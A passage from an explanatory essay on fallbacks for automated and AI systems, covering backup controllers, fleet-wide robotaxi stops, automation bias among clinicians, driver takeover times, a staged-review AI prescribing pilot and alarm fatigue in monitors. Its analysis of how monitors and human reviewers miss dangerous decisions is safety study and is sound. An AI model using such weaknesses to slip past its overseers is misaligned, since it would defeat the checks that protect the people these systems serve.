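A simpler controller can keep equipment working where stopping would be dangerous. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris cut wiring and hydraulic lines. The flight-control computers switched to one of the simpler control modes mentioned earlier. The crew spent nearly two hours in the air working through the failures, then landed with no injuries among the 469 people on board.

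The same kind of fallback did not save Air France Flight 447 in June 2009. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls dropped to a simpler mode without the usual automatic stall protection. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then one of the pilots had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The simpler mode worked as designed, but it relied on pilots who were suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, at night, with confusing instruments.

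In Britain's power cut of 9 August 2019, one simple controller worked while others made the problem worse. After a lightning strike, a large offshore wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost simultaneously, and the grid's frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 hertz. Automatic relays then disconnected about 5% of demand, roughly 1.1 million customers, and the frequency recovered. European rules require this kind of load shedding. Everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

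However, about 500 megawatts (MW) of small generators had also disconnected themselves, according to National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the Events of 9 August 2019*. Their protection relays are meant to shut down a generator that has been cut off from the main grid, because it can endanger repair crews if it keeps feeding an isolated stretch of network. The relays treat sudden changes in the timing or frequency of the current as signs of isolation, but the lightning strike and the falling frequency also caused such changes, so the generators shut down just when the grid needed their power.

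About 60 commuter trains around London also stopped, because their electronics shut down when the grid frequency fell below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart about half of them, but the others needed a technician, and some passengers were stuck for hours after the grid had recovered. The shutdown protected the trains' equipment from a frequency drop that lasted only minutes. The designers could have set a longer delay before the shutdown, or let every driver reset the train.

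None of these cases involved a learned model, but a monitor that overrules one would hand over to controllers much like these.

### Everyone stops at once

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Others could have opened the door but were afraid to, because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic on both sides (The Republic).

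A single stopped car is mostly a nuisance, and a company can plan for it. Suppose each of 1,000 cars breaks down in the road once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the company has about one breakdown an hour. One crew that needs half an hour per car could handle the average load, and a few more crews would cover busy periods. But if one fault stops all 1,000 cars at once, 20 crews would need 25 hours to clear the roads. The average number of breakdowns per car may be almost the same in both cases, so a safety target for a single car will not show the difference.

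Cars in a fleet share software, maps, a mobile network and remote staff, so a single fault or blackout can stop all of them at once. Home batteries with identical settings have the same problem, as did the Spanish generators in 2025. Better testing of each unit makes a shared fault less likely, but preventing such a fault from stopping every unit at once also helps.

Grid operators shed load in steps. The owner of the 600,000 home batteries in the earlier example could similarly disconnect them over several minutes, if each battery can safely wait. Waiting is harder for a car that has lost its sensors. A robotaxi company can instead release updates in stages and store on each car what it needs to reach a parking place without a connection. The company also needs enough remote staff and recovery crews for the worst hour rather than the average one.

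California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules requiring companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. The second rule would have helped with the fires during the San Francisco blackout, but only if the cars could still receive the instruction and were not already blocking each other.

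### People follow wrong advice

Experts are a natural fallback for a model that gives advice, since they can reject its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer risk. The radiologists were given suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

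| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The scale has several categories, so some of these errors would not have changed a patient's treatment.

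Explaining the advice may not help much. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. Advice from a fairly accurate model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. When the clinicians also saw an image highlighting what the biased model had relied on, the drop was 9 points. That was not a statistically clear improvement, even though the highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis.

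Neither experiment shows that doctors are better off without AI. If a model is right often enough, following it helps more patients than it harms. But the studies undermine safety arguments based on multiplying the model's error rate by the doctor's. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor working alone is wrong in 20%. If their errors were independent and the doctor's judgement decided whether to accept the advice, both would be wrong in 1% of cases. If the doctor followed the wrong advice 54% of the time, as the most experienced radiologists might have done, both would be wrong in 2.7% of cases.

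Remote workers can also be wrong. Robotaxi companies told Senator Edward Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office reports that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. The ability to refuse advice can keep a car from repeating a person's mistakes, but the car may then reject every suggestion and stay stuck, a possibility that Smith raised after the blackout.

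### People take over late

Drivers, by contrast, often have only seconds to act. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control of an automated car travelling at 70 mph. With no emergency and no time pressure, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The UN rules for automated lane keeping, described earlier, let a car begin its stopping manoeuvre ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over. That would have been too soon for the slowest people in this study, although drivers usually react faster when they see danger.

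Watching the road is not always enough for a person to be a safe fallback. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Although they had been told to supervise the system and most were watching the road, 21 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. Some had seen it in good time but expected their car to deal with it, so the automation's good performance seems to have made the drivers a worse fallback.

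EASA warned aviation authorities in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that people may trust a system either too much or too little. It suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. The role of the driver on the test track probably isn't, but a control-room operator's may be if the operator has ten minutes to decide whether to change a pump's settings, has an independent reading of the tank's level and practises the task every month.

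### Letting an AI prescribe acne cream

A pilot in Utah gives the human reviewer a more realistic job by limiting what the AI may do. Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

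The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. It cannot prescribe drugs such as isotretinoin capsules, which treat severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. The AI is restricted to lower-risk treatments because the reviews can find only fairly common errors. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. With no serious errors in 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%. That might be acceptable for errors that usually cause irritated skin, but not for errors that cause birth defects.

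The fallback is also easy, because the system can leave the decision to a doctor when it is unsure, and a few days' delay in treating acne does little harm. Unlike a driver on a motorway, the doctor has time to think. But a reviewer who has just approved 90 sensible prescriptions may approve the 91st too quickly. Reviewers could guard against this by choosing a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice. The company could also return to approving every prescription after a change to the model or poor results in a weekly sample.

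### A thousand alarms for one real danger

People also make a poor fallback if a monitor calls on them too often. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a model's decisions is dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless ones. Over 10 million decisions, the results would be:

| | Dangerous decisions | Harmless decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 99 | 99,999 |
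| **No alarm** | 1 | 9,899,901 |

Only 99 of about 100,100 alarms are real, or roughly 1 in 1,000. An operator who handles 50 alarms a day will see a real one about every three weeks. If each alarm takes 30 seconds to check, finding one dangerous decision takes more than eight hours of checking.

People search less carefully when they rarely find anything. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. In the example, only 1 alarm in 1,000 is real. If the operator missed 30% of the real alarms, the monitor and operator together would catch 69% of the dangerous decisions instead of 99%.

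Managers will also want fewer alarms. Suppose engineers make the trigger less sensitive, so that the monitor raises half as many false alarms but catches only 90% of the dangerous decisions. The operator now handles about 50,000 alarms instead of 100,000, but the monitor misses ten dangerous decisions instead of one. Those ten are spread over 10 million decisions, so it may be a long time before anyone notices them. With the new setting, still only about 1 alarm in 560 is real, so there will be pressure to make the trigger even less sensitive.

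Half of the alarms would be real only if the false alarm rate fell from 1% to about 0.001%. With a second, independent check that had the same error rates, the operator could see only the alarms that both checks raised. About 1 in 11 of those would be real, and they would cover 98 of the 100 dangerous decisions. But both checks may react to the same harmless things, such as shadows, and the second would then remove far fewer false alarms.

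It is often better not to involve a person. If the response to an alarm is to ease off the accelerator for two seconds, passengers may tolerate dozens of false alarms an hour. The same rate would be unacceptable if the response were an emergency stop on a freeway. Waymo's requests for confirmation worked like alarms, and each one caused little disruption until uncertainty about thousands of traffic lights triggered too many in a single afternoon.

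### When each fallback is safe

Stopping is safe if the system can reach a place where it can stay until help arrives, and if nobody needs it to keep working. A train can usually stop safely in open country, but not in a burning tunnel. A car's designer also has to consider what is around and under the car, and whether hundreds of others will stop for the same reason. Smith wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that it no longer covers a car that pauses in live traffic where a human driver would not.

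A simpler controller is a safe fallback if it can handle every state in which it may take over, using sensors that the original failure has not affected. Its designers have to test it with the equipment that depends on it, including the case where every similar unit switches at once. Somebody must also be able to restore normal operation afterwards, which was not the case for half of the London trains.

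A person is a safe fallback if they have enough time to understand the situation and act, and have information that does not come from the model. They also need regular practice and few enough alarms to take each one seriously. Designers can test this by inserting faults without warning and measuring how often people catch them, as the mammography and test-track studies did. Enough people must also be available when many systems need intervention at the same time.

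Sometimes none of the three fallbacks is safe. If a self-driving car might fail to recognise a construction zone at 65 mph, it cannot safely stop in its lane, a backup controller has no simple rule for finding an open lane, and a remote worker cannot be relied on to respond within two seconds. The remaining option is to keep the car off the freeway until its maker can show that it recognises construction zones reliably.
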